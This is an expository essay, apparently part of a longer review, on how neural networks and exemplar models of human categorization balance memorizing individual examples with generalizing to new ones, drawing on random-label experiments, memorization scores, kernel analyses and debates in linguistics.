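Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every training photograph in CIFAR-10 a label picked at random from the ten categories. A photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck", and the other photographs were no help in predicting that label. They trained standard networks on these labels with the same settings as for the true ones. The table shows the percentage of labels each network got right when trained without explicit regularization.

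| Network | True labels, training photographs | True labels, new photographs | Random labels, training photographs | Random labels, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |

All three networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. They did no better than chance on new photographs, because random labels have no pattern that applies to new photographs. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a network learned 95 percent of the random labels.

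These results were a problem for a standard explanation of why learners generalize. If a model is too limited to fit random labels but does fit the true ones, it has probably found a real pattern. Statisticians make this precise with a measure called Rademacher complexity. For two categories, it is the average agreement a model can reach with random labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With high probability:

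error on new items ≤ error on training items + complexity + a small allowance for chance

For networks like these the complexity is close to 1, so the formula guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100 percent. Explicit regularization does not explain why they generalize either. Inception scored 89.1 percent on new photographs when trained with randomly cropped pictures and a penalty on large weights, and 85.8 percent when trained without either. A network can therefore generalize even when it has the capacity to memorize.

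Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, including the random exceptions. They learned the remaining pattern at the same time, so their error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels instead of jumping to chance.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found a sign that a network that fits random labels does not store each example separately, as a lookup table would. As the training set grows, the network can need fewer presentations of each example to memorize it, even when the examples have no common structure. In a table, adding entries would not make the others easier to store. Lookup tables can also generalize if they are small and connected. Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, built layered networks of lookup tables, each limited to a few inputs, and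 trained them by memorization alone. On several image tasks, these networks did far better than chance on new items.

### Why rare examples are worth memorizing

Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can memorize, but not why it would be useful. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that an accurate learner often has to memorize. He began by observing that a category has many subgroups, such as birds seen close up, in foliage or against the sky, and that most subgroups are rare.

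Suppose a learner has 1,000 training photographs from ten categories. Common subgroups make up 70 percent of all photographs. Another 200 uncommon subgroups each make up 1 photograph in 1,000, and 10,000 very rare subgroups each make up 1 in 100,000. On average, 74 of the uncommon subgroups and 99 of the very rare ones will appear in the training set exactly once.

If the learner memorizes the label of a photograph from an uncommon subgroup, it can use that label for the rest of the subgroup. The 74 uncommon subgroups cover 7.4 percent of new photographs, while the 99 very rare ones cover only 0.1 percent. Nearly all the benefit comes from the 74, but the learner has seen only one photograph from each subgroup and cannot tell the uncommon subgroups from the very rare ones. Memorizing all 173 labels does little harm. Ignoring them all would lower accuracy by 6.7 percentage points if the learner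 otherwise had to guess among the ten categories.

Feldman proved a general version:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + *τ* · (expected number of one-off training examples the learner gets wrong)

Here *τ* is the average share of new items that belong to the same subgroup as a one-off example, about 0.0004 in the case above. Feldman also worked out a case with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, where the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are one-offs. The best possible learner has an error rate of about 15 percent, and the rate is about 7 percentage points higher for a learner that doesn't fit the one-offs.

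The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a mislabelled photograph is the only one of its kind, the learner has no better guess than the label it was given, provided that most labels are right. If the photograph has many close relatives in the training set, the learner can detect the mistake from their labels, and memorizing the wrong label can do harm.

The proof assumes that the learner cannot work out a rare subgroup's label from other subgroups, and that its answer for one member of a subgroup carries over to the other members. A nearest-neighbour program satisfies the second assumption by design, but whether a neural network satisfies either one has to be tested by experiment. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical data sets.

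Feldman pointed to indirect evidence from privacy research. Some training methods limit how much any one example can affect the result, which prevents a network from memorizing individual labels. In one comparison, accuracy on photographs of house numbers was 82.7 percent with such a method and 92.8 percent without it. These methods also add noise, which may account for some of the difference.

### Which photographs networks memorize

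Feldman turned the test of retraining without an example into a score:

memorization = (probability of getting the example right after training with it) − (probability of getting it right after training without it)

Suppose networks label a picture of a bee correctly 95 percent of the time when they have trained on it and 15 percent of the time when they have not. The picture's memorization score is the difference, 0.80. A typical picture of a bee scores near zero, because networks can learn to label it from the other bee pictures.

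Retraining a network separately without each of 50,000 photographs would take millions of training runs. For *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70 percent of the training photographs. About 70 percent of the networks were trained on any given photograph and the rest were not, so the researchers could score every photograph using the same networks. They also measured each training photograph's influence on each test photograph by calculating the same difference for the test photograph's label.

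On ImageNet, about 32 percent of the training photographs had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. As a group, the memorized photographs improved accuracy more than randomly chosen ones did, even though they included atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled photographs.

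Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same category by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and only 35 in a set of handwritten digits, which vary much less. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, and 774 of these depended strongly on one training image, as the long-tail argument predicts.

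When they retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training photographs in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. Accuracy on the 888 test photographs in the pairs fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent, which accounts for almost all of the overall drop. Each memorized label helped the network classify a few similar photographs and hardly affected the rest.

Some of these photographs were barely new, because influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or pictures from the same photo session. But more than 80 percent of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those were between similar photographs from different sources.

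### Labels that help other items and labels that do not

In the same experiments on CIFAR-100, 18,099 training photographs had memorization scores above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them strongly affected the network's answer on any test photograph. The other memorized labels may have had weaker effects, or might have helped with photographs outside the 10,000 in the test set. Still, we can't tell from a high memorization score whether a label helps the network classify other photographs. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization research, networks are likely to memorize all very unusual examples, but only some of those examples affect the answer to a new one.

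Memorizing an example's label helps a network classify new items that resemble the example and share its label. If no new items resemble the example, memorizing its label can only help with recall. Such memorization is often harmless, because a network can fit an odd example by changing its answers only for inputs very close to it. The blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes this as distorting predictions locally while leaving the general pattern intact. If the example is mislabelled and new items resemble it, the memorized label causes errors.

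Memorization can also do harm indirectly, by hiding the failures of a bad rule. Suppose a network identifies cows by the grass around them and memorizes the few training cows that stand on beaches. Its training error is then zero, so training does not correct the rule, and the network will miss new cows on beaches. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) showed that such misleading correlations are especially harmful when combined with memorization.

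Later studies support part of Feldman and Zhang's account and complicate the rest. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) extends the removal test to networks that learn from images without labels, and again finds that removing the most memorized images hurts later performance more than removing random ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help with new combinations of their features, which would make them useful beyond their own subgroup.

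Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured memorization by giving each training image an extra random label and training one added layer to predict that label from the network's features. The rest of the network learned only the true labels. On ImageNet, the added layer still learned about 70 percent of the random labels, so the features had to contain a lot of information about individual images.

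Becker and colleagues then penalized the network for features that made the random labels predictable. This raised accuracy on new images by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet, to 68.5 percent, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. They suggest that memorization helps when a data set has too few examples of its rarer kinds. The ImageNet result does not directly contradict Feldman and Zhang, because the penalty suppresses any image-specific information, whether or not the network needs it to predict the true label. Feldman and Zhang's score can also miss pairs of similar training images, because when only one is removed, the network can still predict its label from the other.

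### Scoring the rule and the exceptions separately

In all these studies, memorization counts as useful only if it improves answers to new items. But people also want to know isolated facts, such as the name of a country's capital, even if these facts don't help with other cases. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) therefore analyses a task that rewards both generalizing to new items and memorizing isolated facts.

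Each item in their task is a list of random numbers. A hidden rule multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and gives the label +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. A fraction 1 − *ε* of the training labels follow this rule. The remaining fraction *ε* are "facts", whose labels come from a coin toss. The learner does not know which labels are which, and it receives two scores:

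- The *memorization error* is the share of the facts in the training set for which the learner gives the wrong label.
- The *generalization error* is the share of new items for which its answer differs from the rule's.

A learner that knew only the rule would have a generalization error of 0 and a memorization error of 50 percent, because half of the coin-toss labels match the rule by chance. A lookup table that guessed on new items would have a memorization error of 0 and a generalization error of 50 percent. The learner can't distinguish the facts from labelling mistakes, and they count as facts only because the scoring rewards remembering them.

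Farné and colleagues compared a linear learner, which has one adjustable weight per feature, with kernel learners, which correspond to networks with an unlimited number of fixed random features. A kernel learner answers by adding up its similarity to every stored example, each multiplied by a learned weight, as ALCOVE does. In their setting, the behaviour of a wide range of kernels depends on only two numbers, so a simple kernel can represent them all:

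similarity = *a* · *ρ* + *b* · *ρ*²

Here *ρ* measures how closely two items match. It is 1 for identical items and typically about 0.01, positive or negative, for unrelated items with 10,000 features. The first term lets each stored example slightly affect the answer for every new item, and over thousands of examples these effects add up to the rule. The second term is *b* for an item compared with itself but only about 0.0001 · *b* for unrelated items, so the learner can store an exception while hardly affecting its other answers.

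For the squared-error version of the learner, with regularization of strength *λ*, the weights on the stored examples are approximately:

weights = (*a* · *G* + (*b* + *λ*) · *I*)⁻¹ · *y*

*G* is the table of matches between training items, *I* has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *y* is the list of labels. *b* and *λ* appear only as a sum, so they have the same effect on new items, and both prevent single labels from distorting the rule. But *b* improves recall, because it also adds to an item's similarity to itself when that item reappears, whereas *λ* worsens recall because it only weakens the fit.

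The table gives the error percentages from Farné and colleagues' equations when 10 percent of the labels are random, *a* is 1, and there are about 2.2 training items per feature. No learner could have a generalization error below 20.1 percent with these data.

| Learner | *b* | *λ* | Generalization error | Memorization error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, almost no regularization | 0 | near 0 | 22.9 | 19.6 |
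| Linear, best regularization for the rule | 0 | 0.94 | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| Kernel for a common network type (ReLU), best regularization for the rule | 0.36 | 0.58 | 20.8 | 1.3 |
| Best-balanced kernel | 0.94 | near 0 | 20.8 | 0 |
| Kernel with a stronger memory term | 3 | near 0 | 21.4 | 0 |

The linear learner must sacrifice some accuracy on the facts to learn the rule better. A kernel learner can use its extra capacity to avoid this tradeoff if the kernel divides that capacity well between the two terms. If *b* is too small, the learner needs regularization, which makes it forget facts, and if *b* is too large, it learns the rule less well. The best ratio of *b* to *a* rises with the share of facts, from 0.94 when 10 percent of the labels are random to 5.3 when half are.

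This success has two limits. With the hinge loss, another common measure of error, no kernel combined perfect recall with the lowest generalization error that regularization could reach. The squared-error learners also improve more slowly than the best possible learner, since four times as much data eventually halves their error on the rule but cuts the best possible learner's error to a quarter. It is an open question whether any network can match that faster rate and still memorize the facts.

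### What exemplar models have in common with this

Exemplar models also use the same store of examples to handle exceptions and new items, as did the language program that kept every odd spelling. A kernel learner doesn't label its stored examples as following or breaking the rule, and no stored example contains the rule. The learner applies the rule by adding up weak similarities to many examples, and it recalls a fact through a strong similarity to one.

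The GCM has to handle both the rule and its exceptions with a single curve. If its sensitivity is high enough to get an exception right, distant examples have almost no influence. Farné and colleagues found a similar conflict when they used a fixed kernel on real photographs. The kernel that worked best on new photographs was sharper when the learner had to remember every fact than when it could forget some.

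However, the facts in their model differ from most exceptions in exemplar experiments because memorizing them does not help with any new items. In this respect they are like Feldman's very rare subgroups. By contrast, storing "clung" as the past tense of "cling" can help a learner both recall that form and generalize from it, by making "slung" more likely for "sling".

### Learned features and the photographs of cars

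Kernel learners use a fixed measure of similarity, but most networks learn their own features. To test whether learning features helps, Farné and colleagues built a version of their task from CIFAR-10. Cats were labeled +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were photographs of automobiles, each with a random label. The training set had 6,144 photographs, including 1,228 of automobiles, and the generalization test used 2,000 new photographs of cats and dogs.

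They trained a two-layer and a four-layer network of about the same size without regularization. They then froze each network's features and refitted only the final layer at many regularization strengths, repeating this from five random starting points. With random, untrained features, the final layer that did best on new cats and dogs failed to reproduce a substantial fraction of the automobile labels. The two-layer network's learned features improved both scores but did not remove the conflict between them. With the four-layer network's features, the final layer that did best on cats and dogs also reproduced all 1,228 automobile labels.

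Farné and colleagues do not claim that the extra layers caused the improvement, and they do not know how training produces such features. Feldman and Zhang had found a related effect when they took the features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and repeatedly retrained only the final layer on random subsets. Only 38 photographs had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained entire networks, because the features already placed the unusual photographs close to others of the same category. An exemplar model with a fixed feature space can handle an exception only by storing its label, but a network can also learn features that place the exception closer to the rest of its category.

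Recall of memorized exceptions can depend on the steps a network uses to apply the rule. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examines language models trained on reasoning questions, some with deliberately wrong answers. In one task, the model had to identify a linking entity before it could answer. Removing information about that entity from the model's features damaged its correct reasoning and substantially reduced its recall of the memorized wrong answers.

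The automobile experiment was probably easier than learning exceptions to a rule usually is. Automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network could learn to treat them separately. In the mathematical version of the task, facts and rule-following items come from the same source, so a fact can contradict the rule. Randomly labeling some of the cats and dogs would be a harder test. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test by randomizing some of their labels, and the networks remembered every exception but became less accurate on new photographs as the exceptions increased.

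## How to tell recall from generalization

Farné and colleagues could score recall and generalization separately because they chose the labels and knew which ones followed the rule. Nobody has that information about a language model trained on web text or a person who has looked at dogs for decades, and a correct answer alone does not show how the learner reached it. The table compares the nine cases by what the learner or model keeps, where any abstraction is located, and how researchers tested it.

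| Case | What it keeps | Where any abstraction sits | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot patterns | A prototype or the training patterns | In memory, if people keep a prototype | Unseen prototypes, delay, amnesia | Stored patterns alone can explain most of the findings |
| Nine cards | Two prototypes or nine cards | In one or more averages per category | Whether 1010 is easier than 1110 | 1010 was easier during learning, but flexible models can fit either order |
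| Six sorting problems | Eight figures | In attention weights | Turning off attention learning | The exemplar model then misplaced Type II |
| MINERVA 2 | A trace of every experience | In the echo, at retrieval | Probing with a category name | The model returned an average it had never stored |
| Programs that keep examples | All or some training examples | In the similarity measure | Deleting examples | Deletion helped with noisy heart records and hurt with language |
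| English past tense | Connection weights | In the weights | Invented verbs | Networks that knew the real verbs treated invented ones less as people do |
| Rocks and photographs | Averages or single items | In the feature space | Altered copies of trained rocks | Memories of single rocks helped with new ones, while photographs hardly separated the models |
| Nouns in GPT-J | Connection weights | In the weights | Invented adjectives, word frequency | GPT-J kept information about single nouns, even regular ones |
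| Image classifiers | Connection weights | In learned features | Random labels, removal of training photographs | Some memorized labels helped with similar new photographs |

Even models that store every example also form abstractions. ALCOVE does this in its attention weights, and MINERVA 2 does it at retrieval. So we can't tell how much of a learner's success on new items comes from stored examples just by finding that it stores them.

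### What four tests can establish

People's advantage on altered copies of trained rocks is evidence against a model that combines a single prototype with rote recall. It does not prove that people store each rock separately, because a model with several averages per category could also produce this advantage if one of its averages lay near the original rock.

Near-copies also make it hard to say what counts as new. A photograph trimmed by one pixel is technically a new item, but a learner that labels it correctly has done little more than recall the original. With *c* at 2, the GCM gives a copy 0.1 units from its original a similarity of 0.82, a copy at 0.3 units 0.55, and an ordinary new rock at 1.41 units 0.06. Similarity falls smoothly with distance, and there is no point where recall turns into generalization. Researchers can learn more by testing copies at several distances and measuring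 how quickly their advantage over ordinary new items fades.

**Frequency.** Word frequency is useful for studying large language models because researchers can examine its effects without retraining the model. GPT-J's greater confidence in common nouns showed that it retains information about single words, but not that it uses those words to handle new ones. Better evidence for that is an effect of the frequency of a new word's neighbours, the similar words the model already knows. GPT-J chose "pepulativeness", as an exemplar model does when it counts every occurrence of "manipulativeness". However, frequent words also tend to occur in more kinds of text, and a study of existing text cannot vary frequency alone.

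A model that shows no frequency effect may still rely on stored exemplars rather than a rule. ALCOVE, an exemplar model, stops changing its weights once its output matches the target, so an item presented 1,000 times may leave no stronger trace than one presented 100 times.

Retraining a model without an example can show that an answer depended on it. But prototypes and rules are also learned from examples, so dependence alone does not favour an exemplar account. In the earlier example, category A had members at 1, 2 and 9 on a line, B had members at 5, 6 and 7, and *c* and γ were both 1. The table shows what happens if the learner is trained without the member at 9.

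| New item | Model | Probability of A with the member at 9 | Probability of A without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | Exemplar | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 8.5 | Prototype | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | Exemplar | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | Prototype | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Removing the member at 9 changes both models' answers at 8.5, but only the prototype model's answer changes noticeably at 1.5, because A's average moves from 4 to 1.5. How far the effect of a removal spreads therefore helps distinguish the two models. When Feldman and Zhang removed memorized photographs, the drop in accuracy was almost entirely on a few hundred similar test photographs, as it would be in an exemplar model with high sensitivity.

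A removal test can miss an example's effect if the training set also contains a near-duplicate. Feldman and Zhang ran the test by training thousands of small networks, and doing the same with a leading language model would be too expensive.

Success on items far from all the training data rules out copying from a close match, but it does not prove that the learner has a rule. The generalized context model (GCM), for example, stores examples rather than rules, yet it can extend a simple boundary indefinitely from only two of them. Failure on such items does not prove that the learner only memorized, since it may have found a real pattern that holds only over the range it has seen.

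The result also depends on how the researcher measures distance. Two photographs that differ in almost every pixel may be close together in a network's feature space. If a model was trained on much of the web, it may be impossible to show that an item is far from everything in the training data.

### Why behaviour alone may not decide

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1990 that behaviour alone cannot distinguish exemplar models as a class from abstraction models. A learner's answers depend on both what it stores and how it uses that information. If an exemplar model predicts people's answers, a theorist can design an abstraction model that retains the same useful information and processes it to produce the same answers.

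For example, suppose a category has ten birds, of which eight fly, seven sing and six do both. Two then only fly, one only sings and one does neither. If each mismatching feature multiplies similarity by *s*, the summed similarity of a new bird that flies and sings is:

6 + 2*s* + *s* + *s*² = 6 + 3*s* + *s*²

With *s* at 0.5, an exemplar learner gets a total of 7.75 by comparing the new bird with all ten old ones. A learner that kept only four counts (ten birds, eight fliers, seven singers and six that do both) would get the same total, both for this bird and for every other combination of the two features. A prototype that recorded only the eight fliers and seven singers could not, because those counts also fit five birds doing both, which would give a total of 7.5.

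The proof that one large table can replace all of MINERVA 2's traces is a similar case. But such abstractions can take far more storage than the examples themselves. With 30 two-valued features, a learner would need more than a billion counts to match every possible exemplar memory, while keeping a few hundred examples would take much less space.

*The Instantiation Principle in Natural Categories* proposes that people's representation of a category includes detailed information about its varied members. Both exemplar and abstraction models can satisfy this principle.

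Despite Barsalou's argument, researchers can compare two fully specified models. In *On the adequacy of current empirical evaluations of formal models of categorization*, Wills and Pothos (2012) agree that representation and process are hard to separate, but they recommend comparisons like the one between the GCM and the prototype model that Smith and Minda used. Those two models differ almost only in what they store, so a difference in their predictions is informative. Wills and Pothos also criticize the habit of refitting a model's parameters to every data set, which makes it easier for one model to reproduce another's predictions.

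Zubek and Kuncheva argue that, technically, exemplar and prototype theories differ only in how many points stand for a category. Even on that view, researchers can ask how many points a learner needs and where they lie. With networks, they can also go beyond behaviour by inspecting the weights. They can change the training data and train the network again, whereas psychologists cannot restart a person's learning with different examples.

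### Ambridge's case against stored abstractions

Ben Ambridge, who studies how children learn language, defended an extreme exemplar theory in *Against stored abstractions* (2019). He proposed that children store the language they hear and produce new forms by analogy with many stored examples, giving the most weight to those most similar to the new case in the respects that matter for the task.

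He argued that nobody can draw the boundaries of the supposed abstractions correctly. The past tense of "net" is "netted", but "bet" doesn't change. A pattern broad enough to cover both verbs would also allow "setted" and "jet" as the past tense of "jet". English also allows "John frightened Bill" but not "John laughed Bill". A theorist can split each class into smaller ones to exclude the bad forms, but has no clear place to stop. Speakers also prefer new forms that resemble familiar ones, which is hard to explain if they have kept only the general pattern.

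The linguist David Adger replied with a sentence that has two meanings. "Anson kept the picture in the shed" can mean that he stored the picture there or that he held on to the picture that was in the shed. But "Which shed did Anson keep the picture in?" can only be about where he stored it. Adger argues in *Syntax and the failure of analogical generalisation* that a learner who understood the question by analogy with the statement would expect both meanings. In the meaning that the question lacks, "in the shed" is part of a larger noun phrase, "the picture in the shed", and English does not allow this kind of question about part of such a phrase. To recognize that restriction, a learner needs information about structure that is not visible in the string of words.

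Adger's other example is "my neighbour's friend's mother's cat's tail". Children do not hear more than two possessors in a row, he writes, but adults know there is no fixed limit. He argues that surface analogy cannot supply this knowledge, because "my neighbour's cat" and "cat" are different kinds of phrase. A learner has to treat a whole noun phrase as something that can go inside another one.

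These objections are stronger against analogy between strings of words than against a learner that stores each sentence with its structure, though such a learner already has the abstraction in its features.

In priming experiments, people tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard or read. Repeating particular words strengthens this effect only briefly, while the effect of the structure itself lasts much longer. Messenger, Hardy and Coumel (2020) argue in *An exemplar model should be able to explain all syntactic priming phenomena* that Ambridge's exemplar theory cannot clearly explain this contrast without a level of abstract structure.

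Schuler, Kodner and Caplan (2020), in *Abstractions are good for brains and machines*, discussed recordings from monkeys that sorted images blending cats and dogs. Many cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, responded to particular images. Cells in the prefrontal cortex responded similarly to very different images from the same category, and differently to similar images on opposite sides of the category boundary. They concluded that brains store both exemplars and abstractions. They added that deep networks succeed by compressing information into abstract classes and are not meant to represent individual training items accurately.

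In *Abstractions made of exemplars* (2020), Ambridge changed his mind and accepted that the choice between the two theories was "something of a false dichotomy". He still held that people store everything they hear, except what they fail to notice or forget, but he now thought they also re-represent it at several levels of abstraction. He took neural networks, including GPT-3, as models for this. He regarded a category such as "determiner" (words like "the" and "a") as a human-readable approximation of what people and networks learn.

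The networks fit only part of his new position. They form representations at several levels but keep no list of their training examples. Schuler and colleagues' description is also incomplete. Networks that fit a million random labels must retain a lot of information about individual items, because random labels have no abstract classes to learn.

### Enough data to avoid extrapolating

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that neither brains nor networks need to discover general rules for much of what they do. They distinguish interpolation, which is prediction within the range of past examples, from extrapolation beyond it. They argue that a learner with enough varied experience rarely needs to extrapolate. This is their reply to psychologists, who had usually considered interpolation too weak to explain intelligent behaviour.

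A network with about 180,600 weights was trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with *x* between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range as well as the sine formula did, but failed when tested from −15 to 15. Another network learned to continue waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second. It succeeded at 3 and 4, which had been left out of training, and failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

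Hasson and colleagues then replaced the curve outside −5 to 5 with an irregular one generated at random. The sine formula no longer worked there, but the first network, retrained on 30,000 points from the whole range, predicted new points throughout it. They argue that much of the world is like this curve, stable but too complicated for a simple formula. Evolution also fits organisms to their surroundings without representing the principles involved, and an organism may die if moved to a different environment.

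In the curve experiment, though, the training points were only about 0.001 units apart on average. A program that copied the nearest point could have done nearly as well, so this success is close to recall.

The face-recognition network FaceNet was trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people and could then recognize people who were not among them. Hasson and colleagues expect that the same network would do badly on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* also uses simulations to suggest that direct fitting is a workable way to learn to see.

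Other researchers dispute that successful networks interpolate at all. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new point as interpolation only if it lies within the convex hull of the training data. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. As the number of dimensions grows, new points almost always fall outside the hull. For points spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball, preventing this takes roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d* examples, or about 11 trillion when *d* is 100.

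The problem remained when Balestriero and colleagues used features from a trained network. With 10 features, 90 percent of ImageNet test photographs fell inside the convex hull of the training data, but with 30 features only 1 percent did. They concluded that current networks nearly always extrapolate, and that whether test data fall inside the hull does not predict how well a network generalizes.

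In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that items vary in fewer ways than the number of features suggests. He could compress the 128 features in his networks' last hidden layer to eight numbers, and sometimes four, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most test items then fell inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can make items outside the hull appear to be inside it. Every corner of a cube is outside the hull of the other corners, but flattening the cube onto a page can put some corners inside.

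Bonnasse-Gahot did not think the hull was the right criterion either. An item can be inside it and still be far from every training example. In his networks, closeness to training items was more strongly related to accuracy, especially in the best networks. Hasson and colleagues would expect this, and so would an exemplar theorist. But unusual photographs may be harder to classify for other reasons, so the correlation does not prove that the networks classify items by comparing them with nearby examples.

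Networks can sometimes extrapolate beyond their training range. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) examines a theorem by Pedro Domingos that networks are approximately kernel machines, which compute outputs from similarity to training examples. On some very small problems, the networks learned solutions that extrapolated perfectly. With the more complex training methods that larger problems require, they seemed to learn solutions that worked well only within the training range. The sine-wave failure therefore cannot establish a limit on all networks.

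### Three views of retained examples

Some people would say a learner is only recalling if its success on new items depends on examples it has retained. Their best argument is that the learner has only given an old answer to a new question. A nearest-neighbour program labels a new mushroom by copying the label of the most similar one it has stored, which is no use if none of them are much like it. Someone who knew which chemicals make a mushroom poisonous could test an unfamiliar kind. On this view, a high score may only measure how well the training data covered the test.

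The argument is convincing for a program that copies one close neighbour, but less so for a kernel learner that applies a rule by adding weak similarities to thousands of examples, because none of those examples contains the answer. If exemplar theories are even partly right about people, this use of "recall" would also cover much of human categorization. We would then need another word to distinguish remembering a rock's label from correctly classifying a new rock.

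Others hold that success on new items is generalization, whatever the learner stores. Researchers can then measure generalization without settling what is in memory. This definition also fits the mathematics of learning. Cover and Hart's theorem limits how badly a program that only stores examples can do on new items, and it would be odd to say that such a program never generalizes.

The weakness of this view is that labelling a cropped copy of a photograph and solving an unfamiliar kind of problem count as the same thing. A score on new items means little unless we also know how they differed from the old ones. People who describe example-based success as recall are often worried about this, and reporting how far the new items were from the old ones would address much of their concern.

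Houghton and Kapatsinski doubt that the contrast between item-specific and abstract knowledge is well defined for distributed weights. They point to Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, in which the same connections held information about particular verbs and about the regular pattern. On their account, the exemplars and the abstraction are two descriptions of one set of weights. There may be no way to divide a weight into a part that stores "walk" and a part that stores the regular past tense.

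That is a good reason not to expect separate stores for memorization and generalization, but both can still be measured in the network as a whole. Feldman and Zhang estimated how much less often networks got a photograph right if they had not trained on it. Wang and colleagues measured how far a network compressed familiar strings beyond what the grammar allowed. Neither calculation requires dividing a weight into a part that memorizes and a part that generalizes.

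### Where networks differ from exemplar models

Exemplar models show that a learner can store individual cases and still handle new ones. There are three reasons this does not establish that neural networks work the same way.

The generalized context model (GCM) stores each example as a separate record, so a researcher can delete one rock and calculate exactly how every answer changes. Neural networks have no separate records. Many examples alter the same weights, so the effect of any one depends on what the network learned before and after it.

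Networks also learn their features, whereas psychologists usually fix an exemplar model's features before fitting it to people's answers. FaceNet, for example, learns to turn the 145,200 numbers in a picture into 128, so that pictures of the same person get similar numbers. A program can then recognize a stranger from one stored picture by comparing new pictures with it. This is an exemplar method, but most of the ability comes from a similarity measure that the network learned from pictures of 8 million other people.

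The amount of data also differs. In the rock experiments, people saw nine examples of each type, and the researchers could compare every test item with all of them. A language model may train on so much text that a supposedly new question closely matches a training example nobody has noticed, which makes recall easier to mistake for generalization. But a model with room for only a small part of its training text cannot store every example, as the GCM does, so it must lose or compress most of the details.

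### Proofs that nobody had written before

Testing a model on an open problem in mathematics avoids one of these difficulties, because the training data cannot contain a solution that nobody has found. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both proofs have versions in Lean, a program that checks every step. Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

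The theorem is about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A table with 20 rows gives about 2.4 billion billion products. The determinant adds some of these products and subtracts the rest, while the permanent adds them all. A shortcut gives the determinant of a table this size in only a few thousand operations. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

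The models could not have recalled a proof of this theorem, so the result refutes the claim that language models can only repeat stored answers. The proof is also much harder to explain as a slightly altered copy than a correct past tense for an invented verb is. A model can form "ricked" by making one familiar change to a word, but a single false step can invalidate a long proof.

The result does not show how the models found the proofs. Lean checks whether the steps are valid, and it would accept the same proof whether a system reasoned from general principles or adapted old arguments until they fitted. The models were trained on many proofs and may have combined methods from them, much as CHEF altered a recipe for green beans to make one for broccoli. A removal test could in principle show which earlier work they depended on, but it would require retraining very large models without particular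 parts of the mathematical literature.

"Recall" would poorly describe the achievement even if every method in the proofs turned out to have a precedent. Mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known methods, and the hard part is often finding which ones apply and how to fit them together. For VP ≠ VNP, that combination could not have come from a stored proof.
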